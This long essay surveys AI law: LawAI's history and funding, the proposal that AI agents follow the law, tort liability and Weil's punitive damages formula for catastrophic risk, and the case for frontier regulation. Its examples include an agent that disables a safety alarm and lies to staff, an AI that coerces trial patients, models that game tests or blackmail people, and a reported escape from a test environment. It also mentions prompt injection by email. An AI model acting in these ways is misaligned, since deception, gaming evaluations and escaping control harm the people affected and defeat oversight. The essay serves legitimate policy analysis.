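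The Legal Priorities Project first asked which problems legal scholars should work on to do the most good, especially for future generations. It chose AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Its research agenda, published a few months later, dropped climate change as a main subject and named space governance and animal law as possible additions. The subjects ranged widely even within one Open Philanthropy grant, which provided $34,000 to study lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety.

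LawAI says its researchers came to see AI as the most important legal challenge of their time and found little rigorous legal research on it. Their shift to AI was probably gradual. Open Philanthropy also gave the project $170,000 in general support, which it described as funding work on risks from both AI and biosecurity. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates that grant to June 2023. Specialising made practical sense too, because a legislator may badly need someone who understands AI law but has little use for a ranking of the world's legal problems.

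### Three teams

LawAI's US team works closest to current legislation. It drafts model bills, reviews bills written by others and briefs staff in Congress and the state legislatures. It also studies liability, insurance, the powers of regulators and the use of computing power as a basis for rules. In April 2025 it commented on a California working group's draft report on frontier models, recommending changes to how the report treated definitions, whistleblowers and liability. LawAI was satisfied with the final version, though its comments may not have caused the changes. The team's memos on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws circulated in Congress that summer.

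The EU team concentrates on the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes, and regulators and companies have to work out what they mean in practice. With the University of Cambridge and a dozen outside contributors, the team is writing a legal commentary, a detailed guide to the meaning of each provision. It published the first chapters in early 2026. A law faculty could have taken on this project, since commentaries are a traditional form of legal scholarship, but few could assign several full-time lawyers to it.

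Legal Frontiers, the third team, looks for legal ideas that governments may need if AI becomes much more capable. One of its papers examines whether countries could make their promises more credible by using AI agents that obey treaties. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and visiting fellow, has warned that AI could remove the human officials who now limit what an American president can do. The team does the kind of long-range research that FHI did at Oxford, alongside colleagues who know what legislators are asking for.

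### Staff, professors and fellows

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff. GovAI spent more than twice as much that year. LawAI has 28 core staff and expects to increase that number by half in each of the next two years, to about 63 by the end of 2027.

Much of LawAI's expertise comes from people who already work at universities. Winter is an assistant professor at Cambridge. Nine of the 12 research affiliates in the 2025 report hold university posts, at places including Fordham, Alabama and New York University, and Gabriel Weil of Touro is a non-resident fellow. A professor can therefore work with LawAI without giving up tenure, but the arrangement is loose enough that an affiliate may contribute a great deal or almost nothing.

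A four-member board supervises LawAI. Two members, Winter and Martínez, founded the organisation, and the other two, Freund and Robert Trager, have roles at GovAI. They know the subject well, but a board that included someone from outside LawAI and GovAI might be quicker to question LawAI's priorities.

LawAI's fellowships attracted 6,089 applications in 2025, compared with 638 in 2024. Some of the increase came from adding a winter programme, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971, nearly eight times as many as the year before. GovAI's applications had risen even faster a year earlier, so the increases probably reflect demand for jobs in AI policy more than the appeal of either organisation. Fellows work on a research project with a mentor and spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge. LawAI is taking applications for the next Legal Frontiers fellowship until 29 January 2027.

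LawAI also runs three main events, which together had more than 200 participants in 2025. The five-day Summer Institute in Virginia introduces lawyers to the field, and the four-day Cambridge Forum covers European AI law. The third was a two-day workshop at Christ's College, Cambridge, where legal scholars and AI researchers discussed law-following AI. These events give LawAI some of the benefits a university centre gets from seminars and visiting scholars.

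In 2025, two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Two more scholars and a former summer fellow were due to follow in 2026. Research scholars are LawAI employees, so these moves are better evidence that LawAI trains its own staff well than that a short fellowship changes careers. Five people are still a useful addition to a new regulator that is short of specialists.

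### Advice on the European code of practice

The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Winter advised the European AI Office on legal questions while Anderljung of GovAI and other experts were drafting the code, particularly its chapter on safety and security. LawAI does not identify any provision that changed because of Winter's advice, so his influence is hard to judge. Such access is still notable for an organisation that had spent only $1.1 million two years earlier.

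That same month, Winter told a committee of the European Parliament that AI agents should have to follow the law and that the AI Office needed more capacity. He pointed out that Meta had reportedly offered a single researcher €190 million, more than the office's budget. He may well be right about the budget, but he had advised the office, and former colleagues of his were working there or about to start, so LawAI is not a fully detached judge of the office's performance.

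Because Winter also holds a post at Cambridge, it is difficult to say how much LawAI's independence mattered here. Officials could have wanted him as a professor, as the institute's director or simply as someone who knew the Act. But LawAI gave him a team of lawyers working on the same provisions, which an assistant professor would not normally have.

### Law-following AI

LawAI's best-known idea concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) proposes that developers design such agents to refuse illegal orders, and that the law require this where the stakes are high, above all in government. The proposal is meant for future agents that could do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert.

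They begin with an agent that is loyal to its user and ask what it does when breaking the law would help that user. A law-following agent refuses, while what they call an "AI henchman" obeys the law only when that serves its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Human accomplices are a risk to a criminal because they may have a conscience, act on impulse or testify in return for a lighter sentence. An AI henchman need not have any of these weaknesses, and its user could erase its memory. Some customers would prefer a henchman, since every legal limit makes an agent slightly less useful to its user. The market may therefore supply them unless the law prevents it.

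Legal duties apply to persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so an agent told to follow the law currently has no law to break. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares the instruction to saying that cows should follow the law. The Fordham article proposes making agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. Many offences also depend on what the offender intended, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how courts should apply that requirement to a machine. For now, they treat an agent as breaking the law if a person who did the same thing would probably be breaking it.

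Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into computer code, which works badly for words such as "reasonable". Language models can read the statute itself, look up recent cases and refer unclear questions to a lawyer, so the proposal is much more practical than it would have been ten years ago. It overlaps with the legal alignment research that Noam Kolt leads in Jerusalem, but O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize duties that the state would impose and enforce more than that research does.

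They mainly want agents to obey the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They accept that an agent might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk, as people do. They are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond government.

In their most striking example, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse such a plainly illegal order, and a president who needs many people to cooperate has to worry about each of them refusing. That protection disappears if the officers have been replaced by agents with no built-in respect for law. The threat of punishment may not deter the president either. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers,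 and lawyers disagree about whether this could cover a military order of this kind. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that agents in government should have to demonstrate that they follow the law before they are deployed.

The example is a good argument for acting in advance, because liability is weakest when the state is the offender. But a president willing to order a murder might also order technicians to remove the agents' restrictions. The requirement would need an enforcer outside the president's control, such as a court or a legislature with access to the systems.

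Criminals are harder to reach because they would choose agents without legal restrictions. In a second example, an extortion gang's agent finds a teenager who has just made about $100,000 from cryptocurrency and threatens to send fake sexual images of him to everyone he knows. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical controls to keep these unrestricted agents off large-scale computing infrastructure, but these would not stop a gang with modest equipment of its own.

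### The main objection

In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Katalina Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, finds the legal half of the proposal quite workable. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds and property owners' associations, which are not legal persons but have tax numbers and separate assets, and can be sued or fined. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. A regulator could license an AI agent in much the same way and collect any fines from money set aside for it.

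The technical half is the problem, because developers do not know how to make an advanced agent reliably follow any set of rules, including legal ones. In experiments, some models have recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass, and others have deceived and blackmailed people despite explicit instructions not to. An agent could therefore obey the law throughout its certification and break it later, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Certifying such an agent might do harm by falsely reassuring the public or by helping its developer defend itself in court.

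Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the arguments about values that legal rules were supposed to avoid.

The proposal's narrow scope is a reasonable answer to this second point, because the letter and spirit of the law rarely diverge on murder or extortion, though they often do on tax. It does not answer the first, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default. But the first objection applies equally to training an AI on its developer's own values, so it is a reason to test and monitor agents, not to prefer company rules to law. Hernandez Delgado recommends both testing and monitoring, through a benchmark for legal compliance and controls that continue after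 deployment. Agents can also fail without deceiving anyone, as with the unopened copyright notices in the experiment Kolt helped run.

### Who pays for LawAI

LawAI's legal name is still Legal Priorities Inc, and its American tax filings give a fuller financial history than its annual report. The figures up to 2024 come from *Legal Priorities Inc*, a summary of those filings by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. LawAI itself reported the 2025 figure.

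| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |
| 2025 | – | $5.1 million | – |

After Delo, several funders linked to effective altruism gave the project grants. By July 2022 the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, had given nearly $1.2 million, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, about as much as the project spent in all of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $260,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $130,000. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November. The organisation's revenue fell by a third the next year, and by the end of 2023 it had less than three months' spending left.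 LawAI's staff did not have the salary protection that a tenured law professor would have had in such a year.

In 2024 LawAI received a single payment of $4,974,689 from the National Philanthropic Trust, more than it had received from all donors in its first four years. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, records the payment. The trust manages donor-advised funds. A donor gives it money, takes the tax deduction and later recommends a recipient, and the public filings name the trust but not the donor. Another $245,000 came through Vanguard Charitable, which works the same way. The Future of Life Institute gave $15,000.

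Open Philanthropy has published three grants to LawAI, totalling $279,000. That is about 2.5% of the $11.2 million LawAI took in from 2020 to 2024, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was a minor funder.

Open Philanthropy may have given more through the National Philanthropic Trust. In 2023 the trust paid the project $34,000, exactly the amount of Open Philanthropy's grant for research on South Asian lawsuits. If this was the same money, Open Philanthropy has paid LawAI through the trust before and could also be the source of the much larger payment. This is only a possibility, because many other donors use the trust and Open Philanthropy does not publish all its grants. Grantable's list is also incomplete. It omits Open Philanthropy's $170,000 grant and leaves about $2.4 million of LawAI's 2024 contributions unexplained.

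In its report for 2025, LawAI thanks foundations and individuals without naming them and promises to remain "independent of commercial or political influences". Outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the main donors are. Donors' influence matters because LawAI advises legislators on rules that could cost AI companies a great deal of money. LawAI's income from services was $151,273 in 2024, under 2% of its revenue, which is too little to give clients much power over it.

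LawAI's reserves at the end of 2024 were enough to cover its 2025 spending, but they would not last long if it grows as planned. Founders Pledge recommends LawAI to donors and argues that it could use considerably more money, partly to hire operations staff so that its lawyers can do more legal work.

### Two other ways to recruit law professors

The Vista Institute for AI Policy runs courses and a workshop on AI law and policy for students, and chooses most of its fellows from the people who attend. Some fellows do their own research with a mentor, while others work as research assistants to law professors, according to Granted AI. A professor who is curious about AI can therefore get help from someone who already knows the subject, without applying for a grant or changing jobs. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities acts as Vista's fiscal sponsor, which has spared Vista some of the work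 of setting up an organisation.

In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Vista three times the total of all its published grants to LawAI. It describes Vista as an academic field-building organisation, which suggests that it saw a shortage of people as well as research in AI law.

Professors lead the Center for Law & AI Risk. Its co-director Yonathan Arbel holds a chair at the University of Alabama School of Law, according to LawAI's *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*. An established professor may be better able than a think tank to persuade other professors that catastrophic AI risk is a respectable subject. The centre's known support came from a different donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $134,000 in general support from him. Arbel is also a senior research affiliate at LawAI, so the two organisations recruit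 from a fairly small group of scholars.

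## The case for liability: making developers pay for catastrophic risk

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Supporters of governing AI this way argue that a developer that expects to pay for the harm it risks will look for good precautions itself, including ones no regulator has thought of. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, has tried to extend the argument to catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. His proposal would require big changes to American law, which is poorly suited to handling even a moderate AI accident.

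### One accident under current law

In a hypothetical case, a water company uses an AI agent to manage the chemicals at a treatment works. An alarm keeps interrupting the agent's work, so it switches the alarm off and tells staff that everything is normal. Chlorine gas leaks and injures 40 people, whose losses come to $50 million. They sue the model's developer.

The victims' most obvious claim is negligence. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused their injuries, and that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates. Duty is fairly easy to prove, because American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care when creating a risk of physical harm. To prove breach, the victims might show that the developer skipped a test that its competitors routinely run. Courts treat a failure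 to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and GovAI's Markus Anderljung.

Causation is harder to prove. The victims must show that the missing test would have prevented the leak, for example because the developer would have seen the fault and delayed the release. Their physical injuries count as damage, but a nearby hotel that lost only bookings would probably recover nothing. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim.

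Product liability depends more on the model than on the developer's conduct. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. A manufacturer is liable for a faulty individual item, such as one from a contaminated batch, however careful it was. But every copy of the model has the same fault, so the victims would have to claim a design defect. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a sceptical essay, explains that the test for design defects in an influential 1998 restatement of the law weighs risk against usefulness, which is close to negligence. Some courts ask instead whether a product was as safe as people expect. That test would help the victims, since people don't expect an agent to switch off a safety alarm and lie about it.

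This kind of claim also requires that someone sold or distributed the product, so it would fail if the developer had been running the agent only for its own purposes. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law covers incidents like this but product liability does not.

The strictest claim would treat the developer's work as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains to general readers that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm that follows even if they were careful. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The chlorine victims would probably lose on this claim because courts usually apply the rule to the user of a dangerous thing, not its seller. AI agents may also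 soon be too common to meet this test.

### Why negligence may deter too little

Weil came to AI from environmental law, according to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, and he analyses it much as economists analyse pollution. The developer collects the profits from a model, while most of the risk falls on people who have no say. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* has been retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and should appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Open Philanthropy's description of its small grant to Touro does not name this article.

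Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains his doubts about negligence. Victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. If nobody can reliably predict or control a model's behaviour, the only way to prevent the injury may be not to build or release the model, and Weil writes that current law does not count that as a reasonable precaution. A careful developer could therefore release a dangerous model and leave others to bear the remaining risk.

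Economists usually illustrate the difference between negligence and strict liability with driving. Under negligence law, a court considers whether a lorry driver drove carefully, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Strict liability makes the driver pay for every accident, so the driver has a reason to skip trips that are worth less than the risk they create. Strict liability would likewise give an AI developer a reason to delay or cancel a release, as well as to test more.

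Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the law-following AI proposal, thinks Weil is wrong about the law. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for example, OpenAI defended itself by saying it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

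A jury could probably blame a developer for releasing an obviously dangerous model, as Ramakrishnan suggests. Weil's concern is more persuasive when the danger is less obvious, because the jury would then have to decide whether the release as a whole was worth the risk. That is much harder than deciding whether the developer skipped a standard test.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Under strict liability, the victims in the chlorine case would win, but the rule would do much less about the harms that worry Weil most. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. A developer that will never pay for these uninsurable risks has too little reason to prevent them.

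Weil wants courts to charge developers for such risks in advance by adding punitive damages in smaller cases with similar causes. His example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults in a limited way. The court would therefore award the patients compensation plus a sum for the catastrophe the developer risked.

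*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive award to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable harm that could be expected when the developer trained or released the model, calculated as the size of the possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

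Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a one in ten million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. Suppose the same flaw has a one in a thousand chance of causing a near miss, the chlorine leak. The developer pays only if the leak happens, so for its expected payment to equal $10 million, the award must be $10 million ÷ 0.001, or $10 billion. The formula gives the same answer. The leak would do $50 million of harm with a probability of one in a thousand, so CT is $50,000. CP for all the victims together is $50 million, which is 1,000 times CT, and 1,000 times N is $10 billion.

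The E terms divide the damages between different kinds of accident. Suppose the model also had a one in a thousand chance of causing a $50 million accident through a simple arithmetic error. Deceiving the staff is more closely linked to catastrophe than an arithmetic error is, so let EP be 0.8 for the leak and 0.2 for the error, with an average of 0.5. CT is now $100,000. The awards would be $8 billion for the leak and $2 billion for the error, and the expected total would still be $10 million.

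Under the formula, a developer can lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or by eliminating near misses completely. If it halves the chance of a near miss such as a leak but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, the award doubles, so the expected damages stay the same.

Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that a court could estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the chlorine victims would share $10 million, and the developer's expected bill at the time of release would be $10,000, a thousandth of the risk it created. The formula achieves its purpose only if courts use the probabilities at the time of the decision.

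Those probabilities are very hard to estimate. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in 100 million, the award could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators test which routes to catastrophe a model could take and how likely it would be to take them. The total would be a minimum, since testers will miss some routes. Jurors would have to rely on what a reasonable developer could have known at the time and ignore what the accident revealed. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure, but current tests probably could not give even the right order of magnitude.

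### Insolvent developers and compulsory insurance

A huge award deters a developer only if the developer could pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover entirely or mostly. The $10 billion award is within that limit. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the award would be $100 billion, which would be too large to insure even though the method is meant to deal with uninsurable risk.

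Weil's main answer to insolvency is compulsory insurance. A developer would have to buy cover before training a model and again before releasing it, and models with more dangerous capabilities would need more cover. If no insurer offered a policy the developer could afford, the developer could not train or release the model. He still proposed this, along with strict liability and punitive damages, at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Some states, including California, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change that rule too.

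Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because he thinks it works better when a developer might go bankrupt. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and it must choose one of three safety programmes. The costs and probabilities below are his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if uninsured | Fair price of $20 billion of cover |
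|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $100 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $20 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability without insurance, the developer would choose the basic one, because the advanced programme costs another $40 million and reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a reason to do more, since it may escape liability if it takes reasonable care.

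On his own figures, a negligence rule improves things only a little. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would still choose the basic programme, which would cost $60 million including the expected loss. It would move up to the advanced programme only if courts accepted that as reasonable care.

Compulsory insurance gets the same result without asking a court to judge the developer's care. With $20 billion of cover at a fair price, the programme and premium together cost $210 million for the basic option, $150 million for the advanced and $220 million for the comprehensive, so the developer would choose the advanced programme. This assumes that the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and price them accurately, which is hard when there have been so few claims.

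### The nuclear precedent

Insurance markets for AI disasters may remain thin even if the law requires cover. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that an insurer can't easily list what might go wrong. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that how much liability is reasonable should depend partly on whether insurance is available.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a regime modelled on nuclear power. A frontier developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for a defined class of catastrophic accidents, and victims could not sue anyone else. With a cap, insurers know the most they could lose. Because only the developer is liable, they don't have to cover its suppliers and customers for the same accident, so they can offer the developer more coverage.

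A cap on liability seems to encourage recklessness, but according to the paper, bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. This is a fair answer if the cap is at least as high as the developer's combined assets and insurance, but a lower cap would protect shareholders at the victims' expense. Under any cap, developers would also not be liable for the full cost of the largest harms, which Weil's punitive damages are meant to cover.

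*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers according to risk. The paper argues that this would produce less litigation than punitive damages and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. Developers would also pay even if no near miss ever occurred, which is an advantage over Weil's proposal. But officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that he asks juries to estimate, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for low premiums.

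### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would owe none. Weil accepts that courts could not drop this requirement for AI alone, and he knows of no precedent for basing an award on risks that never materialised. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

But a state legislature can't override the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $10 billion award is 200 times the chlorine victims' losses. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone harmed by an AI catastrophe.

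The best reply to the constitutional objection is that Weil's awards would be meant to put a price on risk rather than to punish. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) also offers some support. The Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, and the leading opinion pointed to the much larger loss that TXO's scheme could have caused. But that loss would have fallen on Alliance, the party seeking damages, and later decisions are stricter about such awards, so the objection remains a serious threat to the proposal.

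### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil concedes that his framework would work poorly if near misses were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be. The framework deters large disasters only if smaller, more likely accidents are linked to them. If AI progress suddenly became very fast, courts would also have no time to decide early cases. With a statute, developers could at least know in advance what they would have to pay.

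He also admits that developers might learn to eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. The formula can't prevent this, because a developer with no near misses never pays punitive damages. A deceptive model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would cause no near misses before then.

Insurance helps if executives are overconfident, because an insurer assesses the risk itself before agreeing to a policy. It helps much less if the first accident is the catastrophe. The insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little more reason than the developer to worry about harm beyond that limit.

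### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would suppress useful services. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. If developers had to pay in all such cases, they would make their models refuse too many reasonable requests.

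Weil responds that the government should subsidise useful kinds of AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to block any answer that could lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy could prevent this only if it rewarded specific capabilities in specific situations, and no government is likely to manage that.

Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing for everyday services but less convincing against a rule limited to extremely dangerous capabilities. He sees problems with that rule too. A court might agree that the ability to attack power stations is abnormally dangerous, but it would then have to decide whether the same is true of the ability to find flaws in complicated software, which defenders also need. Once many models have such abilities, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers. Weil's proposal would be much easier to apply if a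 legislature listed the abnormally dangerous capabilities in advance.

Other scholars disagree about how far strict liability should go. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying it to all AI harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that when a developer adds a filter to block harmful content, the law could treat every failure of the filter as a malfunction, making the developer liable because it tried to make the system safer. He calls this a "perfection tax". Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries regardless of fault, so the chlorine victims would win.

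They would also have a good chance under a compromise Ramakrishnan proposes within negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that clearly violated people's expectations of safety, its victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Either version would make many ordinary cases easier to win, but neither would solve the problem of uninsurable risk.

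### Proof, open models and small firms

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that an AI model caused their injury, but not that a particular lapse by the developer did. Weil considers proving the effect of a lapse a major obstacle because AI models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates the difficulty, since judges often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In one case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard hours earlier. The court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. Under strict liability, victims might bring less evidence of carelessness, and judges might then be less willing to relax those rules.

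Open-weights models make proof especially hard. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs that may link the model to a cyberattack. After an open release, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore reward the riskier form of release. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a jury may find the release itself careless.

If victims could trace the attack, strict liability might be too harsh on open developers. It would take no account of the benefits of open release, such as independent safety research and less concentrated market power. Many open developers also earn little from the people who download their models, so they could not easily pass on the cost of insurance.

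Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that differing state liability rules would put smaller companies at a disadvantage. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to him. In principle, liability should cost a small developer with a weak model very little, because damages depend on the harm caused. Weil's insurance requirement would also depend on a model's dangerous capabilities. A small company with a very capable model would find the premiums much harder to afford than Google would. But compulsory insurance matters most for such a company, because it has less to lose in bankruptcy.

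### Incentives to avoid finding out

Liability can discourage developers from investigating their own models. A test that reveals a danger gives victims evidence that the developer knew about it, which may expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this the most troubling side effect of tort law, because society depends on these companies to discover what their models can do. Strict liability would not remove the problem, since evidence of wrongdoing would still tend to increase damages.

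He suggests that legislatures could order extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose the harm it caused. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators. This threat could deter directors even when the company is insolvent, although no director could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to verify safety claims or decide who is liable. It proposes detailed safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields. In its comments on California's draft report, the Institute for Law and AI also argued that transparency rules would make liability work more efficiently. A regulator or a statute would have to require developers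 to keep and share records, so on this point liability depends on rules made in advance.

### How central liability should be

Weil nevertheless puts liability at the centre of AI policy, as the title of his later article, *Instrument Choice in AI Governance: Liability as the Indispensable Core*, shows. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had described tort law as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, that developers impose risks on other people. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas a court can make a developer pay for harm without specifying how the developer should have prevented it.

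He accepts that liability has limits. In a post for the Institute for Law and AI, he explains that safety research is a public good. Competitors can use one company's discoveries without paying for them, so even a company that pays for all the harm it causes will do too little research. This is a reason to fund safety research publicly as well as impose liability.

Ramakrishnan was briefly closer to Weil's position. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging. He now argues that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and must let independent experts or officials check that they do.

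## The case for rules made in advance: agency authority and regulatory design

By 2026 Ramakrishnan had come close to the view, published by GovAI researchers three years earlier, that the law has to prevent harms no court could repair afterwards. Advance regulation does this by requiring a developer to meet conditions, such as passing tests, making disclosures or obtaining a licence, before it builds or releases a model. This works only if officials know what to require and have the legal power to enforce it, and both are in doubt in the United States.

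### Why frontier models might need their own rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument in detail. Its 24 authors included Noam Kolt, Robert Trager and Cullen O'Keefe, who was then at OpenAI. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The definition covers models that only might be dangerous because the rules would have to apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. It excludes narrow systems, such as one built to find toxic molecules. Their developers can foresee the danger, so existing law can deal with them more easily.

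Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have sometimes emerged suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Even without them, a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities afterwards. For example, telling a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. A model may therefore become more dangerous after it passes its tests, even if its developer has not changed it.

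Knowing about a danger is also not enough to control it, which Anderljung and colleagues call the deployment safety problem. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email for an AI assistant to read and carry out. The harm often depends on what the user does with an answer, which the developer can't know when building the model.

Once a developer has trained a model, its capabilities can spread quickly. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model files in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online in breach of the terms. No regulator can recall a model once criminals or hostile governments have a copy.

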